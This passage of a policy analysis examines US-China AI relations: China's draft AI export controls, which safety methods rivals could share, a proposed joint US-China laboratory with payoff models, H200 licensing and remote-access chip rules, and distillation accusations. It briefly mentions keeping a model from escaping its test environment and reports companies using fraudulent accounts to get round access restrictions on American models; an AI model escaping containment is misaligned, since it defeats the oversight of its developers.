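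The draft covers the weights of models that meet any of three thresholds, as well as the private work behind them, such as source code, designs and training methods. The thresholds are two trillion parameters, a world top-ten ranking, and 10²⁶ operations in training, the last of which also appeared in the Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights. The restrictions on chip design begin at the 14-nanometre generation, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This is close to the limit Washington set for processors in 2022.

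A ministry spokesperson also gave familiar reasons for the controls, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The spokesperson warned about AI that can write and modify malicious code by itself, and said that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might use it against infrastructure and defence industries. This is a respectable argument, but it supports restricting AI exports on national security grounds, a practice that Xi had accused others in July of overstretching.

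China itself defines national security broadly. In a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes, Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security because it safeguards the country's core technologies. Several of the proposed controls, including those on frontier models and chip design, seem intended more to protect such technologies than to prevent attacks. The draft would also apply when a foreigner takes control of Chinese technology by buying the company. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators made the companies reverse the deal after a security review. Under the draft, a similar purchase would need an export licence.

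The draft's exemptions are broad, however, which makes it more consistent with Beijing's rhetoric than it first appears. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies could use automatic licences, which let an export go ahead once the company registers it, for open-source development, joint research using foreign resources, work on international standards and computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad. The ministry said the measures were not aimed at any country, whereas the American chip rules of 2022 were written with China in mind.

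How much openness would survive depends on how the rules treat the next generation of models. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit, but its weights are already public, so anyone may still download them. Alibaba has said that it plans models with between five and ten trillion parameters. If it finished one next year and wanted to publish the weights, it would probably need an automatic licence, because the exemption for public technology wouldn't clearly apply to weights that weren't yet public. Alibaba would very likely get the licence under the policy as the ministry describes it, but the government could refuse permission when relations with Washington were bad. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final.

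Alibaba would need an export licence to let a foreign bank install one of its unpublished models of that size on the bank's own computers, but not to let the bank use the same model online. Beijing would thus make Chinese AI easiest to use in the form that the provider can switch off, which is how American companies usually sell theirs.

Of the three demands, the draft weakens the call for open access least, since the published models that developing countries use would stay available. It weakens the call to end restrictions more, because Beijing can no longer easily object to the principle that a government may hold back advanced AI for its own security, though it can still object to the scale of the American controls and their focus on China. The draft also makes a Chinese demand for American core technology harder to imagine, because China would be guarding the same kind of technology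 itself. Liu Chong's formula describes this position fairly well.

The draft may also give Beijing something to bargain with. In recent years China has used its export list largely as leverage, since it can withhold things that other countries need, especially the technology for processing rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that the proposal showed how fragile the trade truce was, and she thought it only a matter of time before Washington responded with its own restrictions. Triolo expected Beijing to retaliate in the same way if Congress tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment. At Geneva the Chinese delegation could only protest against American controls. With its own list, Beijing could offer to relax some restrictions in exchange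 for chips, but American companies would have to want Chinese models badly enough for Washington to agree.

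## Proposals to share technology, from safety methods to a joint laboratory

The proposals to share AI technology come from academics and analysts, who differ widely on how much to share. Neither government has offered to pool its AI research with the other's. The most cautious proposals would limit cooperation to safety methods that reveal little sensitive technology. Paul Triolo wants Washington to loosen some export controls, although he thought that neither government could be seen to concede anything on them. Philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib go furthest and would merge a leading American AI laboratory with a Chinese one.

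### Which safety methods give little away

A common worry is that sharing safety methods also improves a rival's AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to train the model. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also makes the model more useful, so it sells better.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for kinds of cooperation that avoid this problem. They rated four areas of safety work against four risks of cooperating: advancing the most capable AI anywhere, helping the rival's AI in particular, exposing other sensitive information, and giving the rival a chance to do harm.

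| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

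Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a threshold of risk at which a developer must act. They are the strongest candidate for sharing because writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. The incident channel depends on such work, since the two governments need a common definition of an AI incident before either can report one. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues think, however, that Chinese misuse of these bodies is the exception rather than the rule.

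Verification means checking a claim the other side has made, for example that a training run used no more computing power than declared. The inspector needs to learn only whether the claim is true. The Open Skies Treaty worked on this principle. Its members let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

The risks of checking data centres are harder to contain. An inspector counting chips may also see how the building's security works. A country that helps write the checking software might hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which is sensible but offers no guarantee.

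Sharing evaluations can be risky. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to get better results from it. Simply telling earlier language models to "think step by step" improved their performance on many tasks. A country that shares such techniques helps others get more out of their own models. A bioweapons test also reveals specialist knowledge and gives anyone who wants to build a dangerous model a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk.

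Shared infrastructure means software and computers. Sharing software for running evaluations reveals little, but a cluster of chips that the two countries bought for safety research could also be used to train a model for military use.

These ratings make MacCarthy's certificate look riskier than the exchange of best practices that Bessent expected. The certificate depends on evaluations for cyberattacks and bioweapons, two subjects where cooperation could reveal the most, whereas most of the exchange would count as protocols.

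The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only risk. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperating in each area. This omission matters, since protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little new. If both countries wrote down a procedure their companies already followed, neither would lose anything and no model would become safer. Verification looks like the better area for cooperation, since neither government will take the other's word. But methods for checking how someone has used computing hardware are still at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering.

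They address the worry about capability by choosing topics where the side effect is small. That works for protocols and verification, but not for training methods, which would most directly make a Chinese model safer. For those, a better answer is that researchers have already published many of them, and refusing to discuss a published method with Chinese officials protects nothing. China has supplied more foreign co-authors to American AI safety researchers than any other country since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student prize essay from 2026, finds that joint research on governing AI intensified while cooperation between the governments broke down.

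A shared safety method may also be of little use to a laboratory that lacks the computing power to apply it. Industry observers told Euronews for *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. Beijing could use this to argue for linking safety cooperation to chip access. The argument is weak on its own, because a laboratory that has put capability first would probably use extra chips for capability too.

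### Nuclear locks for the Soviet Union

The United States has given safety technology to a rival before. In the early 1960s, it shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks, then new, prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries clearly stood to gain from preventing accidental detonations, and the first locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

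The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this case and later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). In the 1990s the United States declined to share its more advanced locks with China. It also withheld them from Pakistan, although it later paid for other measures to protect Pakistan's arsenal. Hostility alone can't explain the difference, because the Soviet Union of 1962 was a far more dangerous enemy than the China of the 1990s.

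Ding's explanation is that the technology had become more complicated. Engineers had built the later locks deep into the warhead, so they could hardly explain a lock without explaining the weapon. Besides a written description, the recipient would have needed practical help from people who had done the work, and such help requires scientists on both sides who know and trust each other. American and Russian weapons laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s while securing Russian nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories had only begun to do so when accusations of Chinese spying ended their exchanges.

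AI safety includes both simple and complicated technology. A rule about when to alert the other government can be written on one page. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones takes a lot of trial and error, and an engineer who came to help would learn much about how the company builds its models. According to Ding, the two countries could share the rule now but would need years of contact between their experts before they could share the training methods. They also don't yet have the institutions to share those methods. Asia Society found that neither government has a body with both the skill to evaluate models and authority over national security.

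Sharing nuclear lock technology was less risky than sharing AI safety methods in one respect, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But a lock can make a government more willing to keep bombs ready for use, just as a safety method can make a company more willing to release a model. Washington accepted that side effect in the 1960s because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans. The same reasoning supports helping a Chinese developer keep a model from escaping its test environment, as long as the help doesn't make the model much more capable.

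### Triolo's case against the American restrictions

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, Triolo criticizes "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it runs on. He says its supporters first wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, but came to concentrate on China from about 2021.

He estimates that the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them with less to spend on research, and says China has retaliated by restricting rare earths. He also argues that nobody can write worldwide safety rules without China, and that the controls keep China from taking part.

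His most serious argument is about the risk of war. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If Beijing also comes to believe this, and thinks American companies are nearly there, it may be tempted to attack their data centres or move against Taiwan, which makes their best chips. This could happen even if Beijing were wrong about who is ahead. His occasional co-author Alvin Wang Graylin was blunter. In Lindsay's podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called the fear that China would win the race if America slowed down "complete BS". That is too confident, since nobody has tested what China would do.

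The essay makes five requests:

- a channel between the two governments for discussing AI, and artificial general intelligence in particular, with confidence-building steps that could include fewer controls on hardware for inference (running a finished model);
- a revival of the series of international safety meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023, with Britain as mediator and China as a full participant;
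- the publication of model weights, with an entirely open-source industry as the final goal;
- a place for Chinese companies in industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, where American developers work together on safety;
- a campaign to educate the public about the risks of the rivalry.

Two of the essay's requests are large, even though it doesn't propose that Washington abolish all chip controls, hand over chipmaking tools or build anything jointly with China. One is to ease the controls on inference hardware. The essay itself explains that Washington cared about these controls because reasoning models and agents do much of their work while running, so the chips that run them matter more than they did for simple chatbots.

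Open weights would be an even bigger step, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give their most valuable property to everyone, including criminals. Triolo wants transparency because outsiders can't tell how close a secretive company is to a breakthrough. That concern is reasonable, but the remedy has been hard to defend since Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model finds software flaws so well that publishing its weights would have let attackers everywhere exploit the flaws before anyone could repair them.

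Triolo's position seems to have changed too. His summer 2026 follow-up in The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, doesn't repeat the call for an open-source industry and lists the security of model weights as a topic for US-China talks. The other proposed topics are similarly modest: evaluations of dangerous capabilities, advance notice of high-risk models, incident reports, crisis communication, and limits on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and help with biological weapons. He accepts that the United States may protect its lead and "restrict specific transfers". He also thinks any proposal to give China a defensive version of Mythos would be "politically radioactive" in Washington.

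In 2025 he wrote that American policy would continue to prevent progress on an international safety regime. The agreements of September 2026 weaken that claim, because they were reached with most of the chip controls still in force. He could fairly answer that the agreements are a long way from common safety rules.

**Military use** is the main objection to loosening the controls, because armies can also use civilian chips. Triolo replied in 2025 that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no military links. In 2026 he added that there was no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon uses American models and Anthropic has engineers inside the National Security Agency.

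This is a useful corrective to the habit of treating every Chinese company as part of the army, but it describes present behaviour. Triolo writes in the same essay that this could change quickly, because Beijing can make a private laboratory serve as a national asset without formally taking it over and would probably expect companies to cooperate with its military priorities. An American official deciding on chips that will last for years has good reason to worry more about that power than about the companies' current behaviour.

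### One laboratory for both countries

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the same fear of war as Triolo, that a country losing a race for decisive military technology has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. Lawfare published the proposal on 23 April 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, also hosts it.

Some proponents of sharing AI technology reject disarmament, the obvious remedy from the Cold War. Both sides gain by building fewer missiles because they can spend the money on schools and hospitals instead. Frontier AI is different because the same model may help an army and cure diseases. Two countries that gave it up would be safer from each other but would lose cures and economic growth.

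They would rather have both countries get the technology at the same time. Both can use the same model at once, so the leader could let its rival catch up by sending a copy. But nobody would trust the leader to send its best model, because it could hand over an inferior one and keep the better one secret.

A joint laboratory is their answer to this problem. If the laboratory is the best in the world and both countries receive what it makes, each knows that it has the best AI available. Their plan has these main parts:

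1. A leading American developer and a leading Chinese one would merge, combining their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. OpenAI and DeepSeek are the example, and the authors call the result "OpenSeek".
2. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it, so that it soon had more computing power than anyone else.
3. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to the country's politics and values.
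4. The two countries would divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

An essay they published a month earlier also proposes one American and one Chinese chief executive, equal control by the two countries, and an equal split of the profits between them through tax.

The fourth part changes the nature of the proposal. Copying a model is nearly free, but the chips that run it are expensive, and two countries can't use the same chip at once. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a model is worth little to a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival. An equal split would therefore require Washington to let China use a vast number of advanced chips, which is what the export controls exist to prevent. The joint laboratory would involve every grade of technology sharing except perhaps the sharing of chipmaking tools.

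*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists sharing safety research and making soft commitments to share AI's benefits among the ways to reduce racing. It proposes soft commitments on the grounds that hard ones are likely to be technically infeasible.

### When pooled research removes the gain from racing

The earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. It might make sense to run with a 9.5-mile head start, but two runners who start even should call the race off if they can.

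A slightly fuller example shows what this depends on. It scores the outcomes for two countries, A and B, using illustrative numbers throughout. A country that gains a decisive lead in AI scores 100, and one that falls decisively behind scores −100. If both have the best AI at the same time, each scores 40. An open race lowers each country's score by 10, whoever wins, because of accidents and wasted effort.

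If A and B are equally likely to win the race, the possible payoffs of 100 and −100 cancel out, and each can expect −10. With a joint laboratory, each gets 40, so neither has reason to prefer the race.

Now suppose A is ahead and has a 90% chance of winning. Its expected payoff from racing is 90 for the likely victory, minus 10 for the possible defeat and 10 for the cost of racing, or 70, so it would rather race. With these payoffs, A prefers the joint laboratory only if its chance of winning is below 75%.

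Goldstein and Salib argue that cooperation makes more sense the closer the contest is, and they wrote when DeepSeek's R1 had made it look close. The proposal's first political problem is that a president who believes his country is well ahead, and wants to stay there, can accept all their reasoning and still refuse.

They also consider that a lead may grow by itself, because better AI helps build still better AI. They say this gives the leader more reason to race, but that two equal rivals each gain little from a small extra effort, because the other can match it. The second claim is doubtful. If leads grow by themselves, even a small early lead is valuable, and two equal rivals may race hardest of all.

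The other problem is secrecy. Suppose A and B both join the laboratory, and A also starts a secret national project that costs it 5. A gains a decisive lead if the project overtakes the laboratory; otherwise, the laboratory carries on as before. The table shows what each country can expect when such a project has a 5% or a 30% chance of success. If both countries run secret projects, at most one succeeds.

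| What the countries do | 5% chance of overtaking | 30% chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Both rely on the laboratory | A 40, B 40 | A 40, B 40 |
| Only A has a secret project | A 38, B 33 | A 53, B −2 |
| Both have secret projects | A 31, B 31 | A 11, B 11 |

At a 5% chance of success, neither side gains by cheating, and B does better to stay honest even if it suspects A. At 30%, A raises its score from 40 to 53 by cheating. B would then fall to −2 if it stayed honest, so it cheats as well, and both end up with 11. Racing becomes advantageous again once the chance of success passes one in twelve.

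*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) compares AI to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others has no reason to leave the group. The comparison fits the 5% column well. In the 30% column, however, one hunter has a fair chance of catching the stag alone, so trust is no longer enough to keep the group together.

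The risk of detection can restore cooperation if discovery would break up the laboratory and start an open race. Even in the 30% case, a one-in-five chance that B discovers the project before it succeeds is just enough to make A better off staying honest.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training the most powerful models takes a huge industrial site, which is hard to hide, and that the two countries would need to watch only for models that might beat the laboratory's. They cite the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces. They admit that those checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and see this as a further reason to settle other disputes, including the one over Taiwan.

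Their reply holds for a country starting from nothing, which would need a conspicuous amount of new computing power. But a member of the joint laboratory would already have a copy of the best base model in the world, researchers who knew how the laboratory had trained it, and half of the computing power for running it. Chips that run models can usually train them too, so a government could use part of its share for a secret project without building a new site. The laboratory would make a secret project less necessary but also easier to start. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of verification promising but immature.

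The example also assumes that AI offers a decisive prize, which some people doubt. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a Brookings podcast, finds that calling it a race oversimplifies the two countries' goals. If the prize were smaller, with the winner scoring 50 and the loser 30, an even race would be worth an average of 30 after subtracting the 10 points lost by racing. The joint laboratory would still be better at 40, but two governments would be unlikely to merge their best companies for such a small improvement.

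### Keeping the laboratory ahead and secure

The whole plan depends on the laboratory remaining the best in the world. If OpenAI and DeepSeek merged, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba would still compete with them from the start, and any of the three might build a better model within a year. Goldstein and Salib rely on government money and the best researchers to prevent this. But government money would have less effect in the United States, where private investment drives AI.

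International projects have a worrying record for speed. ITER, the fusion reactor that rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private startups are on track to overtake it. Delays to ITER do little harm to national security, but if a joint AI laboratory fell behind, its members would still face the race they had tried to avoid.

A commercial precedent, the research laboratory Microsoft opened in China in 1998, is more encouraging. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research worldwide. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company. Supporters of a joint laboratory can rightly point to the invention, and opponents to the help that American ventures of this kind gave to China's technology industry. Goldstein and Salib would welcome both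 results.

They also view theft differently for the same reason. They expect the staff to exchange ideas freely and describe leaks between the two countries as a feature. This answers the usual complaint that China would learn American secrets, but only for someone who already accepts the aim of equality. It doesn't address theft by outsiders. Two governments, two sets of staff and two national copies of each model would give North Korea or a criminal group more targets. Standards for protecting weights would help, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop them together if they shared only general methods and kept their own security arrangements confidential.

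Military use is a weaker objection to the joint laboratory than to Triolo's proposal, because the laboratory's founders assume that both armies would use its AI. They argue that neither army would gain a decisive advantage, since both would have equally good AI. That argument has some merit as far as the two countries are concerned, but equal AI doesn't mean equal military power. The side with more drones, ships or factories might gain more from the same model. The arrangement would also do little to reassure Taiwan or Japan, because it would give China's armed forces the best AI in the world.

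The laboratory would also have to survive a crisis, which would depend partly on where its computers were. Goldstein and Salib don't specify a location. If the computers were in Nevada, the United States could seize them on the day the partnership ended, and China would be left with a copy of the last model and its own share of the chips. Dividing the training computers between the two countries would reduce this danger but make training large models slower and more difficult.

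### Who would control it

The joint laboratory would concentrate the world's most powerful technology in one institution under two governments. Goldstein and Salib treat domination as something one superpower might do to the other, and they propose equal control to prevent it. They also argue that a single laboratory would be safer than two racing ones, because each side in a race cuts back on safety for fear of falling behind. That is plausible, but only independent developers close to the frontier could notice the laboratory's mistakes, and the plan works only if no independent developers are that close.

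The plan does not answer the objection that equal control by Washington and Beijing would do little for anyone else. Citizens of both countries would live under governments whose AI no private group could match, and the Chinese version would follow the Chinese state's political values. Other countries would depend on whatever the two governments chose to sell them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes that the United States and its allies combine their resources in an American-led project and build a lead large enough to leave time for safety. It warns that allies left out of the project might withhold their resources and start their own. Allies left out of a laboratory shared with China could do the same. The Netherlands, for example, has chipmaking tools that neither superpower can easily replace.

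The allied project spreads control a little more widely and would be much easier for Washington to accept. But it would leave China far behind, with strong reason to distrust the project's promises about safety and, on Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, some reason to attack. Its proponents think a joint project would at least be harder to portray as an illegitimate American one, but Beijing would probably portray it that way anyway, given how it regards the present controls.

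A related idea is a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, concludes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that what it lacks most is a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. The same is true of the proposal for a joint US-China laboratory, which acknowledges that many details remain to be worked out. OpenAI's shareholders, for example, would need a reason to give half of the company to a partnership with DeepSeek, and no government has yet offered to compensate them.

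A small, jointly owned cluster for safety research would be a more realistic place to start. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that researchers could test methods there for verifying how the cluster's own chips are being used. The cluster could be misused, but the two countries could keep it far too small to train a frontier model. If their engineers couldn't agree on how to monitor a few hundred shared chips, the countries would have little reason to discuss a laboratory with the largest stock of chips in the world.

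## Licensed chip sales and the American case against sharing

American negotiators have kept advanced chips out of their talks with China, but the US government lets American companies sell some chips there under licence. The licence conditions show fairly precisely what it is willing to let China have.

### From the H20 ban to licensed H200 sales

The Trump administration has changed its mind about chip sales several times. In April 2025 it banned exports to China of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It dropped the ban in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the chip. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026).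 The government would collect a 25% fee, and the offer also covered AMD's comparable MI325X (JD Supra, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips. They now judge applications case by case if the chip's memory is below a set speed and its total processing performance is below 21,000. That score combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. The H200 scores about 16,000. Faster chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, still face a presumption of refusal.

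The exporter has to certify that:

- the sale won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
- China's total purchases of the chip won't exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States;
- the sale doesn't break the rules on military users, and the buyer will screen its own customers;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips in the United States before they leave.

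Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 40,000 H200s to Alibaba for a data centre in Hangzhou. If American users have received 300,000 of the chips, all Chinese buyers together may have at most 150,000, so the order is allowed only if other Chinese buyers have taken no more than 110,000. Alibaba would have to describe its security measures and control who rents the chips, and Nvidia would have to give the US government a list of the remote users in China. The laboratory can confirm that the chips are no faster than Nvidia claims, but it can't check what happens to them in Hangzhou, where American officials would depend largely on Alibaba's records.

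If Alibaba wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, American officials would refuse a licence by default, because the easier licensing rules cover only users located in China and Macau. This is odd, since they could probably inspect a Malaysian site more easily than a Chinese one.

The official reason for allowing the sales is commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

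### Why few H200s reached China

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. By July an American trade official said that "very few" had arrived in China and Hong Kong combined. Chinese customs officers were still blocking licensed chips in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The Korea Times reported later that month that Beijing has let a few companies buy capped quantities. Neither government has published a total. Nvidia took a $400 million charge in the first half of the year for H200s it could not sell.

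Beijing mainly wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but it also had practical reasons to be wary of licensed American ones. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, so a company that built its data centres around American chips could lose its supply at short notice. The licence conditions would also give the US government information about who uses Chinese cloud services, which Beijing is unlikely to have welcomed.

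Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had already said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the chip. Roy (2026) recalled the remark in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* when the bureau announced its rule. Beijing can reject the chip and still object to export controls, because a licence leaves Washington in charge of the supply. But the rejection makes limited chip sales a weak bargaining tool. An American negotiator who offered more H200s in exchange for safety rules would be offering chips that Chinese customs officers have been turning away.

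### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. An engineer in Beijing can send a training job to a data centre in Malaysia and download the finished weights. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

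After the administration stopped enforcing Biden's worldwide licensing scheme in May 2025, some Chinese AI companies may also have bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling exporters that such sales had needed a licence all along.

The bureau's rule on renting took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330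 more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

For example, a Malaysian operator that owns 5,000 H200s and rents 600 of them to Moonshot needs no licence if it has no other Chinese customers. It would need American permission to rent Moonshot another 400, even though it already owns the chips and they wouldn't move. An operator that was already over the limit when the rule appeared has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

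The limit is low for a company that trains frontier models. A single H200 licence could cover 100 times as many chips. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, so ByteDance could file for an exemption to rent chips for recommending videos, but not for training a language model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments monthly.

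The Bureau of Industry and Security was apparently not eager to issue the rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman. The New York Times reported that US authorities believe Chinese intelligence had recruited her, a claim China rejects. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, wrote on X that the controversy had driven the rule. The controversy may explain the timing, but Congress had been working on the same problem since at least January.

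### Greer's exclusion and the bills in Congress

Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the Beijing summit in May that the two sides hadn't discussed chip controls. In September he said all security-related controls had been "off the table" in the trade talks, but he didn't rule out new ones.

Beijing seems to have expected such restraint anyway. Paul Triolo, quoted in a South China Morning Post article republished by The Korea Times, says Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement, the trade truce of October 2025. When the remote-access rule came out, the foreign ministry called it coercion and said it broke the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions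 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The published summit outcomes mention no promise about chips, so an outsider can't tell which side is right. Negotiators of a commercial framework could avoid this quarrel by stating whether its members may still tighten their export controls.

Two bills in Congress would go further. One, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the bureau clear authority over rented computing power. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. A data-centre company that challenged the November rule in court could cite the lobbying.

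The Match Act would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to align their sales of chipmaking machines to China more closely with American restrictions. This would include sales of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are less advanced than the ones the Dutch already block. The Senate has added the act to the annual defence bill, which makes it more likely to become law. The act would probably matter more to Beijing than the H200, because China needs such machines to replace American chips with its own.

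### Keeping the lead

The broadest American reason for withholding technology is that the United States is ahead and wants to stay there. Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins". Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation at Geneva in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, argued this more carefully in Senate testimony. Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

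Washington can affect China's supply of chips, but it can't do much about the number of Chinese engineers or power stations. Anthropic has argued that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in the intelligence of their models but that democracies have a large lead in computing power, which, if true, makes the chip lead the one worth protecting.

This is a good reason for refusing to sell Blackwell chips or build a joint laboratory, but a poor one for refusing to share a test for bioweapons, which would give China no computing power. Applied strictly, it would also rule out almost any sale, since almost any sale helps a rival a little. The administration evidently doesn't apply it that strictly, since it licensed the H200.

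### Military use

The Bureau of Industry and Security has justified chip controls on military grounds since 2022. When it tightened them a year later, it called the chips "critical for military advantage". The National Security Agency (NSA) similarly argues that better Chinese models strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

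The concern is reasonable, but chip controls address only part of it. The Chinese army doesn't need to train its own model, because anyone can download Kimi K3. A couple of dozen H200s would run one copy, and export controls are unlikely to keep so few chips out of a country the size of China. The controls can make it harder to train the next model or to run thousands of copies of this one. Those limits matter more for searching for software flaws on a large scale than for using the model as a planning assistant.

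The January rule excludes military buyers, but it permits sales to large cloud companies with many customers. Anyone who finds the military argument decisive would have to oppose the H200 licences, as many in Congress do.

### Distillation and the advisory of September 2026

Distillation is a way to take technology that its owner has refused to share. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of trying to steal abilities from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

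The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a joint advisory by three American security agencies. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to companies evading access restrictions and breaking the terms of use on a huge scale. They call this practice the "critical core" of the six companies' model development.

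That last claim goes further than the details support. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was available before August, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was on general sale for only a few days in June 2026 and the first half of July before Moonshot launched K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have built most of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from them.

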